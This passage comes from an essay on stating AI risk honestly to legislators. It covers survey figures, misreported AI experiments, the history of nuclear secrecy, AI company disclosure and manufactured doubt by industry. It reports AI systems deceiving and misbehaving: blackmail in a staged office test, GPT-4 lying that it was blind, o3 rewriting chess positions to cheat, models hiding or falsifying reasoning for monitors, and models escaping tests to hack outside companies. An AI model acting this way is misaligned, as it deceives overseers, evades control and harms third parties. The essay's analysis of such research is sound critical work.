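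The 2024 survey is the best support for the claim. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the survey's 1,580 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but does not specify which version of the question they answered. It also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. It would be wrong to present that 72% as people who fear extinction, because the 2022 survey's definition of safety research also included work on making AI systems easier to understand.

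So people began repeating the claim on thin evidence, and better evidence arrived later. The claim still needs to mention disempowerment. Grace warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, since some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Her organisation, AI Impacts, has also been careless. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

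These surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, which is useful for a legislator to know, but they don't measure the danger itself. Grace mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than those from people asked in the usual way. She knows of only one such result and doubts it would hold up widely, but she also says the forecasts are rough and experts' answers often change with the wording.

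### The same subject, 3% or 78%

A survey can also make researchers look calmer than they are. A team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, and the title continues, "Our survey suggests not".

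That conclusion does not follow, because a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The team also had separate categories for worries about controlling AI (4%) and about people losing their agency (1%). By contrast, 78% of the experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that statement takes far less worry than naming extinction as one's greatest fear, so both results can be right.

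Who is surveyed matters as much as what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. An adviser looking for support for 50% could truthfully say, "A survey at Harvard put it at about half." The legislator would picture professors, but the respondents were people who had chosen to attend an event about the danger.

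The second and third steps of the check catch all of these errors.

| Claim | What the audience will probably believe | Wording that matches the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction." | Half the profession expects that everyone may die. | "Of 1,580 AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power." |
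| "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity." | Researchers broadly agree on 5%. | "The middle answer was 5%, but many researchers said zero and many said far more." |
| "AI researchers aren't worried about extinction." | Researchers think it won't happen. | "About 3% named it as their biggest worry." |

The second claim is a real Semafor headline, *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the other headlines that week were variations on it.

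### Blackmail in an invented office

People drop the qualifications from experiments on AI systems in much the same way. In a widely reported test from 2025, researchers had AI models act as an assistant at a fictional company. One employee was an obstacle to the assistant's objective, and the company's emails revealed that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Many people heard only that AI blackmails people to protect itself.

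*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that this version omits two details the researchers acknowledged in supplementary material. Their story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal, and it put the model under strong pressure. The test therefore showed that a model could do this when the story steered it that way, but gave little idea of how often a model would do it in an ordinary office.

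An older story lost its context as people retold it. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical document described a test in which the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The model claimed to be blind. The *New York Times* later retold the story under the headline "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". According to Summerfield and colleagues, people who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. Outsiders cannot check how much more help the model had, because the prompts and transcript are not public.

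### Whether the evidence for scheming is weak

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and rarely asked how often the same signs would have appeared by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace went through recordings of his chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

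The review finds similar faults in the work on scheming. Many claims rest on anecdotes, and many studies have no proper comparison group. Few researchers have said in advance what would count as scheming, and many describe the results in words such as "pretending" that assume a humanlike mind. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, though it could just mean that models follow instructions. Other studies gave a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless subject. A model that has to recommend one dessert may also waver when it learns that another is better, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

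The researchers they criticise can reasonably reply that one clear example is enough to prove that something can happen. One group had already said this after a study in which a model hid insider trading from its manager. They wrote that they were offering "an existence proof" and drawing no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Carmakers likewise crash cars on purpose, and people accept this even though most journeys don't end in a crash. It also makes little difference to a blackmail victim whether the system was scheming or playing a part.

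This reply justifies saying that a model "can" do something, but claims with "will" or "often" need the comparisons and counts that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They accept that the evidence is strong enough in some cases, such as the claim that OpenAI's model o3 often cheats at chess. When researchers had it play against a powerful chess program, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Their review is from July 2025, so it cannot show how later systems behave.

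Critics of exaggeration need to check their own figures too. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models used a hint to answer a question. They first say that the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases, but later say that the models *failed* to mention it 20–30% of the time. The second version makes the finding look much less worrying, and it appears where they argue that the finding is weak. This is probably an innocent mistake, but people are slow to notice mistakes that help their case.

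An advocate citing the blackmail test could say, "In a test designed to put it under pressure, an AI model threatened to reveal an employee's secret. We don't know how often that would happen in real use." This takes about ten seconds to say and is still alarming.

### The drone that killed its operator

Some stories about AI risk have no basis at all. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes called off an attack, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

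The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force then denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

Anyone who wrote down the basis for the story before repeating it would have had only a summary of a conference talk, with no paper, data or name for the system. A defender could call the story an educational falsehood in Lepoutre's sense, since it vividly illustrates how a system might pursue a badly chosen goal. But adding the word "imagine" at the start would be enough to make it honest. The chess result is a real example that illustrates a similar point.

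### When "no evidence" means that nobody looked

People who want to reassure the public can misrepresent experiments too. Most listeners will take "There is no evidence that this system is dangerous" to mean that capable testers looked hard and found nothing, but it may also mean that they looked only briefly or that nobody looked.

Suppose a system does something harmful once in every 1,000 uses, and testers run 100 trials. The chance that they see no harm is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If people use the system a million times a day, the harm will occur about 1,000 times a day. Even if the harm occurred in 3% of uses, testers running 100 trials would miss it about one time in twenty.

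These calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which may be false. In one study, models were good at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues, who discuss the study, doubt this means that a model knows when it is itself being tested. But if it does, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

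Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the methods for studying scheming were too weak to support strong claims "either way", and that they wanted better research because they take the risks seriously. A company could easily misuse their review by announcing that government scientists had found no good evidence of scheming. An honest tester would say, "We ran 100 trials under these conditions and saw no harmful behaviour. That can't rule out something rare, or something that happens only outside tests."

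### The adviser's answer, rewritten

The adviser can now answer the legislator in full.

> "I think there is about a one in ten chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The figure is my judgement, because nobody can measure this. Some experts put it near zero and others above one in two. Of 1,580 AI researchers who answered a survey in 2024, over half saw at least a one in ten chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. We will probably avoid a catastrophe, but one in ten is only a little less likely than tossing three heads in a row, and we may not get a second try. I expect this bill to lower the risk, though I can't tell you by how much. Even if I thought the chance was one in fifty, I would ask you to vote for the bill."

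The comparison to coin tosses is for the legislator who hears "10%" as "probably fine", since most people have seen three heads in a row and know that it is nothing remarkable. The adviser had hoped that saying 50% would keep the vote from depending on the exact figure. The last sentence of the answer does this honestly, but it belongs there only if it is true. An adviser who would stop supporting the bill at a risk of one in fifty should work out the lowest risk at which they would still support it, and give that figure instead.

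In a corridor there may be time for only one sentence.

> "I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and that is far too high to leave alone."

The short answer should keep the words "I think" because it leaves out the disagreement among experts. The adviser can use strong language about the figure, as Nanda did when he called his own 10% "ridiculously high", as long as the figure is the adviser's honest estimate. A legislator who replies that nine chances in ten sound good enough has understood the estimate but disagrees about what to do, and the adviser can argue with that without changing the number.

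## Deciding what to withhold about a dangerous technology

An adviser who knows how an AI system could help somebody build a weapon should not explain it to a legislator, who might repeat it. Honesty does not require people to tell everything they know. But someone who wants to hide an embarrassing accident can also say it is too dangerous to discuss, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that is true.

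It helps to separate recipes from warnings. A recipe is information that would help someone cause harm, such as the design of a bomb. A warning is information about the existence or size of a danger, such as the fact that a bomb's radiation keeps killing people for weeks. Governments with nuclear programmes have kept both secret, sometimes under the same law, and hiding recipes has turned out much better than hiding warnings.

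### When a truth is hazardous

Truths of this kind are usually called information hazards, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines them as risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A blueprint for a hydrogen bomb is hazardous because of its details. A general idea can also be hazardous, since a capable reader may need only the hint that fission could power a bomb. Merely demonstrating that something can be done shows rivals that their own efforts are likely to succeed. Drawing attention to published facts can also make them more dangerous, because an attacker would otherwise have many possible methods to search through.

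There is a good case for hiding the recipe for a dangerous technology, because publishing it would give some people who want to do harm knowledge they lack, and hardly anyone else needs it. Voters, for example, can decide whether their country should have hydrogen bombs without knowing how to make one.

The same reasoning does not justify hiding a warning. An enemy can't build a bomb from the news that radiation has made people ill, but doctors, patients and voters need that news. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include truths that merely distress people, so an official who fears panic could call a warning an information hazard. However, Bostrom only catalogues the ways truth can do harm, and deliberately does not weigh these harms against the benefits. Some of the fear officials want to prevent is also useful, as it would have been in the British slaughterhouses, where nobody was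 worried enough about BSE.

Some facts that warn people of a danger can also help others cause it. Announcing that a model can break into most banks would alert the banks, but it would also show thieves which model to steal. Hiding such a fact can backfire because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

### Szilard's pact

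In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about this since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

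By mid-March, teams in New York and Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friends proposed a pact. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr and a rival team in Washington.

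Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused to join the secrecy pact because he disliked secrecy in principle. His team also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. They thought copies of the withheld papers would reach Germany anyway. An American news release had also wrongly announced that the Washington team had already made the Paris team's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

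On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to two ministries about it, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Weart's judgment that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously" may be too harsh, because the paper alerted Germany's enemies as well as Germany, and British research soon showed that a bomb was feasible. But one refusal was enough to end the pact, which shows how fragile such agreements are.

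A second attempt succeeded. In June 1940, with France collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to the editors of American journals and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated each paper to a few experts, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising that those papers would eventually be credited with their original dates. This promise addressed Joliot's worry about credit, and the war had removed most of the other worries. The scheme was voluntary because the government had declined to act. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, judges it very successful and congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation.

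### The graphite measurement

The best-known secret from this period is a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and in spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, decided in Szilard's favour.

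Weart suggests that this may have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon for themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. If they had seen Fermi's figure, they might have realised their mistake.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account. In 1939 Werner Heisenberg had predicted a neutron absorption of 3 millibarns for carbon, the same figure that Fermi obtained, partly through errors in his method. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured 7.5, give or take 1, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Another German physicist soon found that their graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. By February 1942 the German army knew about the boron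 but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was very short of coke, the raw material for graphite, while the Americans found an exceptionally pure supply in Pennsylvania.

Fermi's figure might have made the Germans look harder for pure graphite, but it could not have given them the coke they needed to make it. Keeping the figure secret therefore probably achieved much less than people usually claim. It was still sensible, because Szilard could not have known that Germany lacked the coke, and nobody outside a few laboratories needed the figure to judge how dangerous atomic energy was.

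### Hiroshima's delayed deaths

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published Smyth's history. It described the project's secret sites and the basic physics of the bomb. Smyth intended it for scientists and engineers who could explain the new weapon to their fellow citizens. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, added a foreword telling readers not to ask for more. He threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*.

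Smyth's history gave Americans enough information to begin debating what to do about atomic energy. It also showed other countries which approaches had worked. The Soviet Union quickly translated it, though Soviet spies had already supplied far more detailed information. Publishing it was a reasonable attempt to give citizens the information they needed while withholding what bomb-makers needed.

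Groves was much less open about what the bombs had done. In Hiroshima, Dr Michihiko Hachiya noticed on 17 August that patients who had seemed to be recovering were losing their hair, bleeding under the skin and dying. When American newspapers published such reports, Groves telephoned an army surgeon with no expertise in radiation and asked him to confirm that they were propaganda. The surgeon complied and blamed ordinary burns. Malloy, in *A Very Pleasant Way to Die*, thinks Groves feared that people would class the bomb with poison gas and germ warfare. On 6 September Groves's deputy, Thomas Farrell, told reporters in Tokyo that "no one is suffering from atomic radiation", as *Scientists and Research on the Effects of Radiation Exposure* records.

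Groves may have believed this at first, because most of the project's scientists had expected that anyone close enough to receive a fatal dose would die from the blast or heat. He can't have believed it by the end of November. Kaplan (2023), in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, reports that on 27 November the project's chief medical officer told Groves that 1,300 of about 4,000 hospital patients in the two cities had shown effects of radiation, and that roughly half of them had died. Three days later Groves told a Senate committee that it would take an accident for radiation to kill the average person within range of the bomb, and that doctors called death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die".

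He also denied that the cities were still radioactive, which was fairly accurate. American survey teams had disproved rumours that nobody could live there for 70 years. But his account of the deaths was false, and it protected no technical secrets. A week after he testified, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had surveyed the damage in Japan, gave the same committee the facts.

Senior officials had also lacked these facts before the bombing. In July 1945, five days after the first test in New Mexico, the chief medical officer warned Groves that its dust was potentially a very serious hazard across a band almost 90 miles long. Nine days later, Groves wrote to the army's chief of staff that he expected no damaging effects on the ground from radioactive materials. Malloy concludes that President Truman and his closest advisers knew almost nothing about radiation when they decided to use the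 bomb, although the project's scientists had been studying it for years. A habit of telling people only what they needed for their own work had kept this information from the people deciding whether to use the bomb, though nobody can say whether they would have decided differently had they known.

The committee that heard Groves later drafted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act's definition of the information to be kept secret, as quoted in Physics World, began with "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". Such information was secret from the moment anybody thought of it, unless officials chose to release it. Nine young physicists had already written a manuscript to show that this kind of secrecy was futile, and *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the manuscript became a test of what scientists could say. The law's worst defect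 was that "utilization" could cover a bomb's effects on people, so officials could use a law meant to protect instructions for making weapons to suppress a warning about those effects.

### Fallout from Bravo

In January 1953 a government panel led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, urged the government to be candid with Americans about the arms race. The panel's advice was secret, so Oppenheimer (1953) made the argument publicly that July in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, which calls for candour about nuclear capabilities and policies, closer cooperation with allies, and measures to reduce the danger, including better defences. He wanted citizens to know roughly how much destruction the weapons could cause, which they could learn without seeing a design. President Eisenhower's staff drafted some frank speeches,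 but the one he gave that December mostly promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Events soon forced the government to be more candid than the panel had persuaded it to be. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that it yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 and dropped radioactive debris on inhabited islands. The government tried to control the news, but a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, returned home two weeks later with 23 sick men. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to calm the public, but his assurances in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* compare badly with the documents that the archive later collected.

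| What Strauss told the press | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| The task force had promptly evacuated the islanders. | It took two days, while fallout settled on them. |
| The 236 islanders seemed "well and happy", and doctors expected no illness. | Those from Rongelap suffered severe effects on their health. |
| The fishing boat must have been well inside the danger area. | It was 14 miles outside. |
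| The fishermen's skin damage probably came from chemicals in the coral, not radiation. | Later research put their dose at 290 roentgens. The commission allowed its own staff 3.9. |

Some of these may have been honest mistakes. Strauss inferred the boat's position, for instance, from a report that its captain had heard the explosion six minutes after the flash. But the commission did not correct the public account as it learned more. By 8 May its medical staff thought it unwise to assume that all the fishermen would recover. The commission sent this assessment to its oversight committee in Congress, with a request to keep it quiet because publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions". One of the fishermen died in September.

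The fishermen's doctors wanted to know what was in the radioactive ash. American specialists had a real reason here for refusing to tell them, because the ash contained clues to the bomb's design. But Japan had no law on atomic secrets, so its scientists analysed the ash and published the results. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then used those results to work out how the bomb worked. The refusal failed to protect the design and made the United States look callous.

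Protests spread around the world, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. America's military chiefs quickly rejected the idea, arguing that it would put the country at a serious military disadvantage, but pressure for a halt eventually contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Strauss's assurances didn't prevent the reaction he feared, though people would have been angry about the fallout no matter how honestly he had described it. In February 1955 the commission finally published a report on the bomb's effects, introduced by Strauss (1955). It explained where Bravo's fallout had landed and how people could protect themselves, which would have been more useful to know a year earlier.

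### The magazine and the H-bomb

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had pieced the design together from open sources and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, then explained why he was extending the ban. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry, but he saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

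Warren was right to distinguish the bomb's technical details from the public debate about it, but the ban achieved very little. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes it as one of the few American court orders to stop the publication of a story, and the ban made the story famous. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government gave up. The Progressive ran the article on its cover in November. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb using it. A secret that one determined journalist can reconstruct is already weak, and a court case makes it easier for others to find.

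### Soviet silence

The Soviet Union hid warnings more thoroughly than the United States did. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, and contaminated a large area. Over the next two years, the authorities moved about 10,000 people out of their villages, often without telling them why. The world heard little until 1976, when the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine, and Moscow did not admit it until 1989. The CIA had known for years and also said nothing. The secrecy spared both governments awkward questions about nuclear safety, while people near the plant lacked information that could have helped them avoid contaminated food and water.

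After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the nearest town, and announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. For days, many families kept giving their children milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people in the region who had been exposed as children or teenagers, and the UN's scientific committee on radiation attributes a large share of them to the iodine. A warning about the milk would have prevented many of these cases without revealing anything that could help someone make a weapon.

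Secrecy may also have helped cause the accident. The operators did not know that, in the state their reactor had reached, pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly increase its power, although engineers had observed this effect at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983. Treating accidents and near misses as state secrets makes it much harder for the people running dangerous machines to learn from them.

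### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI faced a version of Szilard's problem in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a description of the model, samples of its writing and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but held back the larger versions. It released two of these in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

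The delay probably made little difference to anyone determined to misuse the model. In August two recent graduates released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Some researchers also complained that the company was using fear to get attention. However, OpenAI was right to withhold the model rather than information about what it could do. Outsiders could read the samples, decide for themselves whether the concern was justified, and use the nine months to work on detecting machine-written text.

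### Models that stay inside the companies

By late 2026 outsiders knew far less about the strongest models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They also said the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models have hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees disagree about whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some want to stop training new ones.

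The sources are anonymous, and contented employees have less reason to call a reporter. But neither company denied the account. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Events earlier in the year support Anthropic's point. In July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards that they use on public versions. There can be a good reason to do this, because testers have to let a model try to do harm to learn the worst it can do. But the hacked companies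 had not agreed to take part. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, pointed out that the safety tests companies publish may not represent how they use models internally.

A model kept inside a company can still act, unlike a blueprint in a safe, so outsiders bear some of the risk whether or not they can buy the product. Both companies deserve credit for publishing accounts of these incidents, but the public learned how worried the staff are from anonymous interviews.

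### What governments know

Governments hold secrets about AI as well. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before companies release them and publishes only some of what it finds. In the United States, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. The tests have to be secret because the Atomic Energy Act still applies and a list of the right answers would itself be instructions for building a weapon. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 on AI and national security came with a classified annex.

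Much of this secrecy is sensible, but citizens can't tell whether officials have found nothing alarming or are withholding what they found. A government could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what kinds of danger it tested for, how many models it tested and how many raised serious concern. This information wouldn't help anybody build a weapon. Governments will be more tempted to hide it as they come to depend on the same models for defence. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both built bombs and reassured the public about them.

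### Weighing secrecy against disclosure

Companies can give good reasons for secrecy. One is the risk of theft, since a detailed account of what a model can do shows criminals and foreign governments that it is worth stealing. Another is misuse, because a full description of how a model broke into a company could help people do the same thing. Security researchers already handle this sensibly by telling the maker of the faulty software first and publishing the details after it is fixed.

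The third is racing. The French paper of April 1939 helped to start official research in Britain and Germany, and a company that announced a great advance in AI could spur on its rivals in the same way. But secrecy can also prolong a race. In 1942 the German army handed its uranium research to a civilian ministry because it saw no prospect of the work helping to win the war. The Americans didn't know this, and spent most of the war racing to build a bomb before Germany, which was no longer seriously trying to build one.

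AI companies are also poorly placed to cite racing as a reason to hide bad news. As Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Every rival learns from such an announcement what is possible. News that the same models are hard to control is more likely to make rivals careful. A company that publishes its triumphs but not its failures of control encourages racing and withholds the best reason to slow down.

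One argument for disclosure is that the people who decide what to withhold can be wrong. Groves, Strauss and the Soviet authorities all misjudged what they could safely hide, and each had a stake in the decision. Outsiders might have corrected them sooner if they had known more. Disclosure also allows consent, since people can't accept or refuse a risk that nobody has told them about. The public never votes on most industrial risks, as a company may point out, but legislators usually know enough about chemical plants to decide how to regulate them.

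Bostrom raises a further difficulty for companies that plan to build stronger models and keep them private. He suggests that a country far ahead in weapons may gain little by going further, because its secrets leak and its enemies soon catch up. If AI secrets leak too, a company that trains a much more dangerous model cannot count on having it to itself for long. Secrecy may give the company time for safety work, but it does not improve safety if the company uses that time to train the next model.

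### A test for a single fact

Someone deciding whether to reveal a fact can ask who could use it to cause harm, whom it would help to judge the danger, and whether they could tell an outside body instead of making it public.

| Fact | Helps someone cause harm? | Helps someone judge the danger? | Who should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few neutrons carbon absorbs, in 1940 | Yes, anyone building a reactor | Hardly anyone outside the field | Cooperating laboratories |
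| Radiation is killing people in Hiroshima | No | Doctors, survivors and voters | Everyone |
| What is in Bravo's ash | Yes, rival bomb designers | The fishermen's doctors | The doctors, in confidence |
| The exact steps by which an AI model broke into a company | Yes, other attackers | Security experts | The company at once, and others after repairs |
| An AI model broke out of its test | Very little | Legislators, customers and other developers | Everyone |
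| How to train the strongest unreleased model | Yes, thieves and reckless rivals | A few expert inspectors | Inspectors, in confidence |

The answer to the third question is often yes. Outside review worked in the case of Breit's committee because his reviewers understood the papers, had no stake in hiding embarrassing results, and could release whatever was harmless. It failed when a congressional committee received the news about the fishermen, because telling the committee did nothing for the public. An outside body therefore needs enough expertise to understand the evidence and the freedom to publish its conclusion even when it must keep the details secret. A partly redacted assessment, like the one the evaluator METR published about Anthropic in November 2026, is much better than none, as long as readers can see where the gaps are.

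Suppose a company shows the adviser a confidential test of an unreleased model, and the result raises the adviser's estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. Telling the legislator 10% would now be a lie, even though the adviser has promised not to describe the evidence. The adviser could say, "I now put it at about 15%, partly because of a test result that I have agreed not to describe. Your committee can ask the company to show it to you in private." The committee needs a way to check the claim because anyone who wanted to exaggerate could also claim to have seen secret evidence. Before signing a confidentiality agreement, the adviser should make sure it allows an answer like this. Otherwise, the adviser may later have to choose between staying silent and relying on whistleblower protection.

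## Recognising when a company understates risk

Before the vote, the legislator will also hear from AI companies, which can afford more lobbyists than the adviser can. A company that wants to avoid regulation can say that experts disagree and that more research is needed, which is often true, so it seldom has to deny that its product is dangerous. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an industry to make a known or suspected harm look more uncertain than it is, and the best-documented case is tobacco.

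### The tobacco companies' research committee

By late 1953 the evidence that smoking causes cancer was becoming strong. British and American researchers had found that people with lung cancer were far more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers, and Ernst Wynder and colleagues had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research and told his employers that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

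In December 1953 the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York and turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and described people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

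Over four decades, the committee and its successor spent roughly $300 million, much of it on scientists' research into the basic biology of cancer and possible causes other than smoking. When researchers surveyed scientists with such grants in 1989, the vast majority of those who replied said that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. So the scientists were not lying for the industry, but the companies pointed to their research as a sign that whether smoking caused disease was still an open question.

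An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind.

Companies also kept their own scientists quiet. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a researcher at Philip Morris, found that rats repeatedly pressed a lever for nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on the finding and closed his laboratory in 1984. He told Congress about it ten years later.

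In January 1954 a careful scientist could still have said that smoking had not been proved to cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies kept saying so long after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that it does in men. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a federal racketeering case that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years. She found that they had denied what they knew about disease and addiction and suppressed research. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

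### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon's scientists began studying global warming in the late 1970s. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed, and found that 63% to 83% of them were accurate. On average, Exxon's scientists projected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched the independent forecasts of the time. They also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and correctly estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

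In public, however, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told a 1997 oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. The same year Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999, ran an advertisement calling climate science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

ExxonMobil denies misleading people, and its scientists did publish many of their forecasts in journals. Supran and Oreskes had also been criticising the company for years. But few voters read climate journals, and publishing forecasts there doesn't excuse telling newspaper readers that such forecasts are impossible.

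### How true results can mislead

A company can manufacture doubt without faking any results. If a product is harmful and 20 honest teams study it, each with a 60% chance of detecting the harm, then on average 12 will find it and 8 will miss it. The company can then publicise those eight, which are all sound studies by independent scientists.

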